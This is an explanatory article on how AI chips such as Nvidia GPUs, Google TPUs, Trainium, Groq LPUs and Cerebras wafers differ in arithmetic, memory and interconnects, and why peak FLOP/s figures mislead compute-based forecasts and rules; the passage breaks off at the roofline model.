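# How AI chips differ, and what that means for forecasts and rules based on computing power

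## What an AI chip does and how its performance is stated

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units, originally developed for computer graphics), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, and leading projects use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips at once.

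Forecasters add up AI chips to project how fast AI will advance. Several governments impose obligations on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful chips. All of them need to measure how much computing a chip can do, and the usual measures rely on a few simple conventions that are easy to misapply.

### Counting operations

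A neural network consists largely of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training and arranged in large grids called matrices. To process text, the chip represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a row of numbers. It multiplies these rows by a matrix of weights, does some lighter arithmetic on the result, and repeats both steps in the next layer. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calls a deep learning model "effectively a bunch of matrix multiplications".

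A very small case has two tokens, with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix of four weights, with the columns (5, 7) and (6, 8). Each token meets each column:

| | Weights (5, 7) | Weights (6, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Token (1, 2) | 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 | 1 × 6 + 2 × 8 = 22 |
| Token (3, 4) | 3 × 5 + 4 × 7 = 43 | 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50 |

The hardware pairs every multiplication with an addition to a running total, and each pair counts as two operations. Each of the four results takes two pairs, so the total is 16 operations. Leaving out the additions of a first product to zero would give 12, but the difference is negligible when rows are thousands of numbers long. Nvidia's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* gives the general rule that multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes 2 × M × N × K operations. If all three dimensions are 8,192, an ordinary size in a large model, that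 is about 1.1 trillion operations.

Each of these is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A figure in FLOP is a count of operations, while FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations a chip performs per second. The difference is like that between kilometres and kilometres per hour. The spelling "FLOPS" is used for both, even by Nvidia, whose matrix guide uses it for a count and whose datasheets use it for a rate. Legal thresholds on training apply to the count, while export rules on chips use the rate.

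Training sets a model's weights by running the model over a huge body of text and adjusting each weight to reduce the model's errors. Inference is running the finished model for users. It takes two operations per token for each weight the token passes through, one multiply and one add. Training also requires a backward pass, which calculates the adjustments and takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per weight per token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this rule to a model that uses 23.4 billion weights for each token. Its main training phase covered 23.8 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.3 trillion trillion.

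When a language model answers a request, the chip first processes the whole input in parallel, in a phase called prefill. It then produces the output one token at a time, each depending on the last, in a phase called decode.

### Number formats

A chip stores each number in a fixed quantity of binary digits, or bits. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different values, eight bits allow 256 and four bits only 16, so shorter formats round more coarsely. Designers also choose how to divide the bits between range and precision. Nvidia's H100 GPU, the industry's usual point of comparison, handles two 8-bit formats, one that covers a wider range of magnitudes and one that is more precise within a narrower range (Nvidia, 2022).

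Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers take up less silicon, so more of them fit on a chip, and the same wires and memory can carry twice as many numbers at a time. Nvidia says the H100's 8-bit formats need half the storage of its 16-bit formats and have double the throughput. Epoch AI treats the doubling as only a rough rule and believes most of the easy gains are gone, because common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

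The higher speed of low-precision arithmetic helps only jobs that can tolerate coarser numbers. Reflection AI trained Beam mostly in 16-bit arithmetic, with 32-bit for the sensitive steps, and used 8-bit and 4-bit formats to make the finished model cheaper to serve. The relevant peak rate therefore differs between training the model and using it.

### Memory and links

The arithmetic units can work only on numbers that have reached them. An H100 holds a model's weights and working data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of five stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor and holds 80 gigabytes. The processor itself contains SRAM, which is much faster but much smaller. The whole chip shares a 50-megabyte cache, and each of the 132 cores has another 256 kilobytes. Weights move from HBM into SRAM, then to the multipliers.

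HBM capacity limits the size of the model a chip can hold. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two H100s. At one byte per weight it fits on one, with little memory left for working data. Training takes far more memory, because the software also stores a gradient (the direction of the next adjustment) and running averages for every weight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the total for a model of this size at 560 gigabytes.

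Memory bandwidth limits how quickly the weights arrive. The H100 moves 3.35 terabytes per second between HBM and the processor, so reading its full memory once takes about 24 milliseconds. In that time the arithmetic units could perform about 24 trillion 16-bit operations, provided each number read is used in enough of them. This is usually the case during prefill, when many tokens share each weight. During decode for a single user, the chip fetches every weight it needs to process just one token, so the multipliers are mostly idle. According to How To Scale Your Model, a computation takes at least as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement, and at most as long as the two added together. Which one is slower depends on the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte moved.

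When a model occupies several chips, they have to exchange partial results, so the bandwidth of the links between them also limits how fast they can work. Nvidia's NVLink connects each H100 to its neighbours at 900 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. That is about a quarter of the HBM bandwidth but seven times what the standard PCIe connection offers. Links between racks are slower. Reflection AI trained Beam on Nvidia's newer GB300 system, in which each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second to the other GPUs in its 72-GPU rack but only 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second to other racks. (Network engineers quote speeds in bits and memory engineers in bytes, which are eight bits each.) Reflection AI arranged the model so that the parts with the heaviest traffic stayed within a rack. Two systems of a thousand chips can have the same total FLOP/s but perform differently on a large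 model if one has slower links.

### Reading the H100's specification sheet

The table lists the main entries from Nvidia's datasheet for the H100 SXM, the version for large servers. "TFLOPS" means trillions of floating-point operations per second, and Tensor Cores are the units that do matrix multiplication.

| Line | Printed figure | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 67 TFLOPS | 32-bit arithmetic outside the Tensor Cores; a minor part of AI work |
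| BFLOAT16 and FP16 Tensor Core | 1,979 TFLOPS* | 16-bit matrix arithmetic; about 989 in ordinary use |
| FP8 Tensor Core | 3,958 TFLOPS* | 8-bit matrix arithmetic; 1,979 in ordinary use |
| INT8 Tensor Core | 3,958 TOPS* | The same with whole numbers, hence no "FL" |
| GPU memory | 80 GB | HBM capacity |
| GPU memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | Traffic between HBM and processor |
| Interconnect | NVLink 900 GB/s, PCIe 128 GB/s | Links to other GPUs and to the host computer |
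| Max thermal design power | Up to 700 W | The GPU alone, without the rest of the server or cooling |

The asterisk leads to a footnote: "Shown with sparsity. Specifications 1/2 lower without sparsity." Sparsity here means that two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip skips the zeros, but the datasheet figure includes the skipped operations. A developer has to prune a model into this pattern to get the speedup. For an ordinary, dense model, the peak is half the printed number, and How To Scale Your Model warns readers to halve it.

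An H100's dense 8-bit rate and sparse 16-bit rate are both 1,979 TFLOPS, because 8-bit arithmetic and sparsity each double the dense 16-bit rate. Someone who finds "H100: 1,979 TFLOPS" in a spreadsheet cannot tell which rate it is, and if they use it for dense 16-bit training, they will overstate the chip's peak performance by a factor of two.

Nvidia also quotes a sparse figure for its newer GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, which it rates at 360,000 TFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides this by 72 to get the speed per GPU, then by two to convert from sparse to dense. The result is a peak of 2,500 TFLOPS, about two and a half times the H100's. Without the conversion to dense, the newer chip would appear to be five times as fast as the H100. The name "H100" is ambiguous too, because the datasheet also lists a PCIe card version with about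 three quarters of the 16-bit speed and a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

A chip's specification sheet gives its peak operations per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real job achieves, and developers usually report it as model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the standard formula as tokens processed per second, times the operations the model needs per token, divided by the chip's peak.

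The results are lower than a newcomer might expect. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 38–43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), which is a good score. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a smaller model, gives an average of around 21% for one long phase of training, with peaks of 31%, and about 8% for a later phase. Beam's main training ran at 21% when steady, but slow warm-up after restarts lowered the average to 18%. A later stage, with inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, ran at 7.7%.

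Some of the shortfall exists even when the chip isn't running a model. *How To Scale Your Model* reports that H100s usually reach only 80–85% of their claimed peak, while Google's TPUs get closer to 95%. *LLMQ* (2025) timed one large matrix multiplication on an Nvidia L40S and measured about 270 TFLOPS, against an advertised 362. The same test on a consumer card, the 5060 Ti, reached 108% of the advertised peak, so the advertised figure is not a reliable upper limit. The larger losses come from waiting for memory, other chips and software. Monitoring tools can hide these losses because the "GPU utilisation" they display may stay high while the chip makes little progress on the model.

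Comparing utilisation between reports is risky because they count different work. Reflection AI leaves out the core of attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, while *Format-Aware Fusion* includes it. This step was only about 2% of the work in Beam's main training phase, but its share grows as inputs lengthen, so leaving it out may explain part of the drop to 7.7%. Utilisation also doesn't account for time lost to failures. Beam's main run recovered from 103 interruptions and took 21.9 days, including 1.7 days that the cluster spent on other work. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that were kept in the final model. Multiplying 77% by the average utilisation of 18% gives about 14% of the computation that the chips could have done at their dense 16-bit peak over the period.

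The utilisation figure can affect whether a model meets a legal threshold. *EngGPT2* calculates its training compute from peak speed and observed utilisation in each phase, and reports a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. That is about 175 times the *EngGPT2* total, so no plausible error in utilisation could put the model over the threshold. For a model near the threshold, assuming 40% utilisation instead of 20% could determine whether the presumption applies.

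### The need for one number

People who add up the world's chips, or who write rules that officials can apply, want a single figure per chip, and they commonly use peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* divides each chip's theoretical 8-bit rate by the H100's 1,979 TFLOPS and reports capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 remains the unit even though it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

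Peak speed is a convenient measure because manufacturers publish it and anyone can check the division, but it leaves out most of the specification sheet. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100 by this measure because their peak speeds are the same, even though the H200 has more memory (141 gigabytes) and more memory bandwidth (4.8 terabytes per second). In *Inference Economics of Language Models*, Erdil (2025) needed memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency as well as arithmetic to calculate the cost of serving a model at a given speed. How operators deploy the chips also matters. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points to systems that run prefill on one set of GPUs and decode on another, which gets more useful work from hardware with the same peak speed.

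Epoch AI introduced a second measure in November 2026, an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the capacity of the world's AI hardware grew 4.6-fold in a year when measured by this index for running AI agents, but 2.6-fold when measured in 8-bit operations. A forecast or rule based on peak operations will miss the faster growth. Anyone using a broader index must first choose which kind of work to measure, because a chip that is twice as good at one job may be no better at another.

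## How GPUs, TPUs and other chips are built

Every AI chip multiplies matrices, and the designs differ mainly in how they get the numbers to the multipliers. In *AI Chip Architectures*, Peake suggests asking where a design keeps data, how the data reach the computing units, what those units look like, and how one chip communicates with others. One large multiplication is enough to show the differences, such as multiplying 8,192 tokens, each a row of 8,192 numbers, by an 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix. The arithmetic is the same on any chip, but different chips move the numbers to the multipliers very differently.

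### GPUs

A GPU is a collection of small processors, called cores, each of which runs a program. The Rubin GPU, which Nvidia began shipping in 2026, has 224 cores on two pieces of silicon in one package, according to Nvidia. Each core contains four Tensor Cores for matrix arithmetic, general-purpose arithmetic units, and its own SRAM. All the cores share a larger SRAM cache, called L2, which sits between them and the HBM.

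Software first divides the result of the multiplication into squares of, say, 128 × 128 numbers, which gives 4,096 squares. A hardware scheduler assigns one square to each core, and another whenever a core finishes. To compute its square, a core needs 128 rows of tokens and 128 columns of weights, about 4 megabytes at 16 bits per number. That is too much to fit in the core's SRAM, so the core processes the data in thin slices. A data-moving unit copies a slice from HBM, through the L2 cache, into the core. The Tensor Cores multiply the slice and add the products to a running total while the data-moving unit fetches the next one. After the last slice, the core writes the finished square back to memory.

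The squares greatly reduce memory traffic because a core uses each fetched number 128 times. The cache reduces it further, because the 64 squares in one row of the result all need the same tokens. The first core to request those tokens loads them from HBM into the cache, and the other cores read them from there. AMD designed its MI455X, a GPU released in July 2026, so that a single memory read can also supply several cores at once.

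Some cores are idle in the last round when the squares don't divide evenly among them. With 4,096 squares and 224 cores, Rubin would complete 18 full rounds and then a last round with only 64 squares, so the cores would be busy about 96% of the time. A smaller multiplication with a 2,048 × 2,048 result has 256 squares. The first round handles 224 and the second only 32, so the cores are busy 57% of the time. Software can choose smaller squares to keep more cores busy, but then it uses each fetched number fewer times.

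A model also does a lot of work between multiplications. Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions, needs exponentials, which the Tensor Cores cannot calculate. As the Tensor Cores have become faster, the exponentials have become more likely to hold them up, and Nvidia gave each Rubin core four times the 16-bit exponential throughput of its predecessor, Blackwell. The chip can also lose time between steps. Each step usually runs as a separate small program, called a kernel, which may have to wait until the previous kernel has written out all its results. Rubin lets a kernel start as soon as the part of the data it needs is ready. These improvements do not raise the chip's peak matrix rate.

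AMD's GPUs are built the same way. The MI455X has 256 cores on eight pieces of silicon. Each core has 384 kilobytes of SRAM and its own data mover, and the cores share a 192-megabyte cache.

A GPU's cores run arbitrary programs, so the same chip can train a model, serve it, render graphics or simulate the weather. This flexibility takes up silicon, because part of every GPU is schedulers, caches, registers and instruction-handling circuits that don't do any multiplication.

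### TPUs and Trainium

Google's TPU uses much less of its silicon for control. Its main component is a systolic array, a grid of simple cells that each do one multiplication and one addition per clock tick. Each cell holds one weight. Token values enter from the left and move one cell to the right at every tick, while running totals move down.

The example from the previous section, with tokens (1, 2) and (3, 4) and weight columns (5, 7) and (6, 8), fits on a grid of four cells. The second number of each token enters one tick after the first, so its product is added to the right running total.

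| Tick | Top left, weight 5 | Top right, weight 6 | Bottom left, weight 7 | Bottom right, weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 5 = 5 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 + 2 × 7 = **19** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 3 × 6 = 18 | 15 + 4 × 7 = **43** | 6 + 2 × 8 = **22** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 18 + 4 × 8 = **50** |

The four results in bold come out of the bottom of the grid. The cells don't read from memory or decode instructions, because their inputs arrive from their neighbours. The array reads each token value from SRAM once and uses it in every cell of a row.

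The cells in the example are idle half the time because the array has to fill and drain. An array of n × n cells needs T + 2n − 2 ticks to process T tokens. Google's recent TPUs have arrays of 256 × 256, or 65,536 cells. The 8,192 × 8,192 weight matrix divides into 1,024 blocks of that size, and 8,192 tokens pass through each block in 8,702 ticks. The cells would be busy 94% of the time even if the array drained completely between blocks.

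Matrices that don't divide evenly into blocks use the array much less efficiently. A 300 × 300 weight matrix doesn't fit in one 256 × 256 block, so the software pads it with zeros to 512 × 512 and runs four blocks. Only 34% of the cells then hold a real weight. With a 128 × 128 array, the size Google used in its TPUs from 2017 to 2023, the software would pad only to 384 × 384, and 61% of the cells would hold a real weight. Many language models split attention into heads that are 128 numbers wide, which fill only half the rows of a 256-row array unless the software can pack them. GPUs have the same problem on a smaller scale, since their matrix units take smaller blocks.

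Too few tokens also leave the array idle. If a new block of weights takes 256 ticks to load, one row per tick, the array needs about 256 tokens per block to stay busy while the next block loads. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists reduced padding among the changes that made open models run well on Ironwood, Google's seventh-generation TPU.

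While a program runs on a GPU, the caches control which data stays close to the processing units. On a TPU, a compiler sets most of this beforehand. It translates the whole model into a schedule that specifies where each block of data sits in SRAM and when it moves. This requires less hardware and makes timing predictable, but it works best when the shapes of the matrices are known in advance.

Amazon's Trainium works in a similar way. Each Trainium3 chip has eight cores, each with a systolic array and 32 megabytes of SRAM that the compiler manages directly. *Trainium3 Architecture*, documentation from Amazon's cloud division, also describes programmable engines for custom operations, support for tensor shapes that change while the model runs, and 16 small cores dedicated to coordinating communication with other chips. Designers add such features because a chip that could only multiply matrices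 would stall on a model's other operations.

Google's eighth-generation TPU comes as two chips with different supporting units around the systolic array. The TPU 8t is mainly for large training runs, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026). It has a unit called SparseCore for looking up scattered entries in large tables, which a systolic array does badly. The TPU 8i is mainly for serving models. Google replaced the SparseCores in the TPU 8i with an engine that combines partial results from different cores, and tripled the SRAM to 384 megabytes.

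### SRAM-based chips

All the designs described so far store the weights in HBM and move them to the processor every time the chip needs them. Groq, whose technology and staff Nvidia took over in a $20 billion deal, left out the HBM. Nvidia says the current version, the Groq 3 LPU (language processing unit), keeps weights and working data in 500 megabytes of SRAM on the processor and reads them at 150 terabytes per second. Rubin reads its HBM at 19.2 terabytes per second.

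At one byte per weight, the 8,192 × 8,192 matrix takes up 67 megabytes, so seven of them fill one LPU's memory. The matrices stay there while token data move in 320-byte packets from memory to a matrix unit, then to a vector unit for the lighter arithmetic, then to the next chip. The compiler fixes the clock tick at which each packet arrives, and the chip has no cache or run-time scheduler. Hardware corrects small differences between the chips' clocks so that the compiler can also time the traffic between chips.

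SRAM takes up more space per bit than DRAM, so these chips hold less data. An SRAM cell usually takes six transistors per bit, while a cell of the DRAM used in HBM takes one transistor and a capacitor, and manufacturers can stack DRAM beside the processor. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fits on a single H100 but needs 140 LPUs for the weights alone. Nvidia sells the LPUs in LPX racks of 256, each with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total, less than half the memory of one Rubin GPU. But an LPX rack reads its SRAM at about 40,000 terabytes per second, compared with 1,400 for the memory in a rack of 72 Rubins. Each LPX rack also has 12 terabytes of ordinary, slower DRAM. Nvidia intends the racks to work alongside Rubin GPUs, which hold the bulky data from long conversations.

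Cerebras keeps everything on one piece of silicon by making that piece very large. Manufacturers normally print many chips on a round silicon wafer and cut them apart. Each chip is at most about 800 square millimetres, because the machine that prints the circuits cannot expose a larger area at once. Instead of cutting the printed areas apart, Cerebras and its manufacturer, TSMC, connect them across the gaps to make a square chip about 21.5 centimetres on a side. The WSE-3, introduced in 2024, has 900,000 small cores with 44 gigabytes of SRAM spread among them. Some cores on every wafer have defects, and the wiring routes around them.

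The wafer does the same multiplication by spreading the weight matrix over many cores, each of which keeps its part in its own SRAM. Token values travel across a mesh of wires, and a core starts calculating when a value arrives. Zeros don't have to be sent, so the design can skip them wherever they occur, while Nvidia's sparsity feature requires them to be in a regular pattern. The wafer's 44 gigabytes of SRAM is nearly 90 times the capacity of an LPU but only about half that of an H100, and the 70-billion-weight model would need two wafers.

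These chips have no HBM, so analysts who use total HBM bandwidth to estimate how fast the world can serve models will leave them out. Adding their SRAM bandwidth to the HBM total would overstate their contribution, because their SRAM holds so little data.

### Ascend, Jalapeno and hard-wired models

Huawei's Ascend chips fall between GPUs and TPUs in design. Each core combines a block of matrix multipliers (which Huawei calls a cube unit), separate vector and scalar units, and software-managed buffers. The 910C, the main model of 2025, joins two processors in one package. In September 2025, Huawei announced the 910C's successor, the 950 series, which has two versions with the same processor but different memory.

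OpenAI designed its Jalapeno chip with Broadcom, a company that builds custom chips for several AI developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed* that the chip draws 700 watts, half as much as Nvidia's GB300, and can run models but not train them. Training needs a backward pass, more memory and usually longer number formats. Designers who leave out the hardware for these can use the space for something else.

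Taalas, a start-up, goes further and builds the weights of one model into the circuits. Its first chip, announced in February 2026, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Because each weight is a fixed part of the wiring, the chip multiplies without fetching weights, and only the token data move. The chip has a little SRAM for the conversation and for small adjustments to the model. A new model requires a new chip, though Taalas says it has to redesign only two of the chip's layers.

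A peak rate in FLOP/s is of very little use in describing such a chip, because the chip cannot run another model and developers cannot use it to train one.

### Flexibility and efficiency

A designer who knows exactly what a chip will calculate can leave out circuits and save energy. Peake recalls that the first TPU, which only ran already trained models, had 29 times the throughput of an ordinary processor (CPU) on neural networks and was 80 times as energy-efficient. A TPU's advantage over today's GPUs can't be inferred from those figures, because Nvidia added Tensor Cores in 2017 and a modern GPU now also does nearly all its matrix arithmetic in fixed-purpose units. The Rubin GPU's peak 4-bit speed is almost three times the TPU 8t's, so a chip doesn't need to be specialised to have a high peak. The benefit of specialisation is better judged by the power and money a chip needs for a given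 amount of work.

Specialising a chip is risky because designing one takes about a year and a half, and models keep changing in that time. A design can become a poor match if the typical width of attention heads changes, or if models shift towards sending each token to a different part of the network. A GPU owner can respond with new kernels, but the owner of a Taalas chip has to buy another. GPUs, TPUs and Trainium have been growing more alike, as GPUs gain fixed units for common steps and TPUs and Trainium gain programmable ones.

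### Software

A chip can run a model only if software exists to translate the model into instructions for that chip. For Nvidia GPUs that software is CUDA, a programming platform from 2006 with a large collection of ready-made kernels. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a framework that calls those kernels, and may never write CUDA code themselves. When they need an unusual operation, someone has probably already published a fast kernel for it.

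AMD's equivalent is called ROCm. AMD's MI455X has higher specified dense 16-, 8- and 4-bit rates than Nvidia's Rubin and 50% more memory, but these specifications don't account for software. SemiAnalysis observes that work on vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open programs for serving models, focuses on Nvidia when a new model comes out, with "passable" support for AMD on the first day.

Google wrote its own TPU models in JAX, and outsiders who used PyTorch, a different framework, had to go through a translation layer. In April 2026, Gupta and Mugazambi announced a preview of native PyTorch support. It includes eager mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it instead of first compiling the whole model. In September, SemiAnalysis described the new software, TorchTPU, as a marked improvement but still in private testing, with an open release expected around October. In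 *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), AWS says that PyTorch users can move to Trainium3 without changing their model code.

Such promises concern whether a model will run, and making it run fast is harder. Google also offers Pallas, a language for writing TPU kernels by hand, because a compiler does not always find the best schedule. Better software can therefore make a chip considerably faster after it is manufactured, so its measured performance depends partly on the software used at the time.

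Software is less of an obstacle for the largest developers, which can pay engineers to adapt their models. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Anthropic runs its Claude models on TPUs and more than a million Trainium chips. A TPU or an Ascend may be much less useful to a small company or a university than its peak rate suggests.

### Joining chips together

The largest models need more memory than any one chip has, so designers connect chips into scale-up groups, with links fast enough for the chips to work on a model almost as one machine. A group's performance depends as much on the shape of the network as on the speed of each link.

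The simplest network is a full mesh, with a direct link between every pair of chips. AMD uses one to join eight MI355X GPUs, the predecessor of the MI455X. Each GPU has seven links, but two GPUs with a lot of data to exchange can use only the one between them. A full mesh of 72 chips would need 71 links per chip.

Switches solve both problems. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, every GPU connects to a set of switches and can send data at full speed to any of the other 71. Each Rubin GPU has 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth within the rack and 0.45 to the network outside, so a model split across two racks sends data between them at less than a sixth of the speed. AMD's Helios rack connects 72 MI455X GPUs similarly. AMD says that the rack has 12 switches, that data passes through no more than one of them on its way between GPUs, and that losing a switch reduces bandwidth by about 8%.

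Google mostly connects neighbouring TPUs directly, without switches. In its three-dimensional torus, each TPU has links to six neighbours (left, right, front, back, above and below), and the last chip in every row connects back to the first, forming a ring. The design is cheap to extend. Ironwood forms groups of up to 9,216 chips, and the TPU 8t forms groups of up to 9,600. But a message to a distant chip has to pass through others on the way. It never needs to go more than halfway round each ring, so in a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. If Google arranged 9,216 chips as 16 × 24 × 24, the longest route would be 32 hops.

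Long routes also use up bandwidth. Cutting the 8 × 8 × 16 torus in half across its long side severs 128 links, 64 at the cut and 64 where the rings close. Each half has 512 chips, so each chip's share of the bandwidth between the halves is a quarter of one link, although it has six links. In a switched rack, a chip could use all its links to reach the other half.

Whether this matters depends on the model. When developers split an ordinary dense model over a torus, chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. Many newer models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks (the "experts"). The experts sit on different chips, so any chip may need to send a token to any other.

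Google therefore replaced the torus in the TPU 8i with a new three-level network called Boardfly. Four chips share a board, and eight boards linked directly to one another form a group of 32 chips. Optical switches connect 36 of these groups, for a total of 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active. The longest route is seven hops, compared with 16 in a torus of the same size, and Gupta and Mugazambi report up to 50% lower latency on communication-heavy jobs. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* gives each chip's link speed as 19.2 terabits (2.4 terabytes) per second, slightly less than Rubin's.

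Amazon made a similar change. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*, UltraServers, its groups of 64 or 144 Trainium3 chips, use switches instead of an earlier two-dimensional torus. Speed comparisons between groups can mislead readers who don't know how many chips are in each. AWS advertises the new UltraServer as up to 4.4 times as fast as the previous one, but a Trainium3 chip has only 1.9 times the 8-bit rate of a Trainium2. The rest of the gain comes from having 144 chips instead of 64. Similarly, according to Tom's Hardware, a Trainium3 chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra at 8 bits, but an UltraServer matches a GB300 rack because it contains twice as many chips.

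Huawei relies on group size even more. Its CloudMatrix 384, from 2025, joins 384 Ascend 910C chips in 16 racks. Copper cables cannot carry the fast signals between chips more than a few metres, so Huawei uses optical links, which reach further but use more power and need thousands of transceivers. The system peaks at about 300,000 TFLOPS at 16 bits, compared with 180,000 for Nvidia's GB200 rack of the same period, which has 72 much faster chips. Huawei has announced groups of 8,192 chips for its 950 series.

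Slower networks connect scale-up groups into clusters. Google says it can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips in a single network with over 1,700 exaFLOPS (1.7 billion TFLOPS). The exaFLOPS figure is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak 4-bit performance.

### Current chips

The table gives peak rates in TFLOPS without sparsity, except where it says otherwise. A dash marks a figure missing from the maker's specification.

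| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Scale-up group | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 GB | 19.2 | 72 | – |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 288 GB | 8 | 72 | 1,400 W |
| AMD MI455X | 5,000 | 20,100 | 40,300 | 432 GB | 23.3 | 72 | – |
| AMD MI355X | 2,516 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 288 GB | 8 | 8 | 1,400 W |
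| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | none | 192 GB | 7.4 | 9,216 | – |
| Google TPU 8t | – | – | 12,600 | 216 GB | 6.5 | 9,600 | – |
| Google TPU 8i | – | – | 10,100 | 288 GB | 8.6 | 1,024 | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 144 GB | 4.9 | 64 or 144 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750 | about 1,500 (whole numbers) | none | 128 GB | 3.2 | 384 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (as announced for late 2026) | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 GB | 4 | 8,192 | – |
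| Cerebras WSE-3 | 125,000 (with sparsity) | – | – | 44 GB SRAM | 21,000 | 1 wafer | about 23,000 W (whole system) |
| Nvidia Groq 3 LPU | – | 1,200 | – | 0.5 GB SRAM | 150 | 256 | – |

Most of the figures come from the chips' makers, including those on the product pages for Nvidia's GB300 and AMD's MI455X. The MI355X rates come from SemiAnalysis' *AMD Instinct MI355X*, and the GB300's power figure comes from its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

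The rule that halving the number of bits doubles the speed no longer holds for several of these chips. Rubin and the MI455X are more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Trainium3 is nearly four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, but no faster at 4 bits than at 8. Its 16-bit speed is about the same as Trainium2's 667 TFLOPS. Designers have used their new transistors for the shorter formats, and comparisons between chips now depend heavily on the format. A Trainium3 has about a quarter of the GB300's speed at 16 bits, half at 8 bits and a sixth at 4 bits.

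Sparse figures have also become harder to convert to dense ones. Dividing by two worked for the H100, but it doesn't for some newer chips. Nvidia advertises Rubin at 50,000 TFLOPS for 4-bit inference, which is a sparse figure, and the dense rate is 35,000. The GB300's sparse 4-bit rate is 20,000 and its dense rate is 15,000, so halving the sparse rate would understate the dense rate by a third. For Trainium3, AWS lists 2,517 TFLOPS as the dense 8-bit rate, the dense 4-bit rate and the sparse 16-bit rate. Halving the 16-bit figure gives 1,258, almost twice the actual dense rate of 671.

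"8-bit" can refer to floating-point numbers or whole numbers. The H100 handles both at the same speed, but the GB300 handles 8-bit floating-point numbers about 30 times as fast as 8-bit whole numbers, a format that Nvidia has almost dropped. Four-bit formats also vary, in how many numbers share a scale factor. If 32 numbers share an 8-bit factor, each number takes up 4.25 bits on average. If 16 share one, each takes up 4.5 bits but is rounded less coarsely. The MI455X supports both block sizes.

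Specifications also change after an announcement. Nvidia's technical description of Rubin lists a memory bandwidth of up to 22 terabytes per second, and 3.6 terabytes per second for the links within a rack. By November 2026, the product page listed 19.2 and 3. A database that still has the older numbers will overstate the memory bandwidth by about 15%.

Power is the least comparable column. The GB300's 1,400 watts cover only the GPU, while the Cerebras machine's 23,000 watts include its cooling and power supplies. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site can house 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which is 2,500 watts per GPU, including a share of everything else in the building. This is for a site running Nvidia's power-management software, which Nvidia says lets operators install up to 40% more GPUs on the same power supply.

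## Why training and inference favour different chips

A Rubin GPU can perform about 1,800 four-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. A Groq 3 LPU can perform only eight 8-bit operations for each byte it reads, because its memory is so fast relative to its arithmetic. Which chip suits a job depends on how many operations the job performs on each byte. Training a language model usually takes thousands of operations per byte, while running the model can take close to one.

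### The roofline model

Engineers estimate the top speed of a job with the roofline model. If a job performs I operations on each byte and the memory delivers W bytes per second, the chip cannot do more than W × I operations per second. It also cannot exceed its peak, P. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool*, the documentation of a program for finding bottlenecks on TPUs and GPUs, gives the rule as:

attainable rate = the smaller of P and W × I

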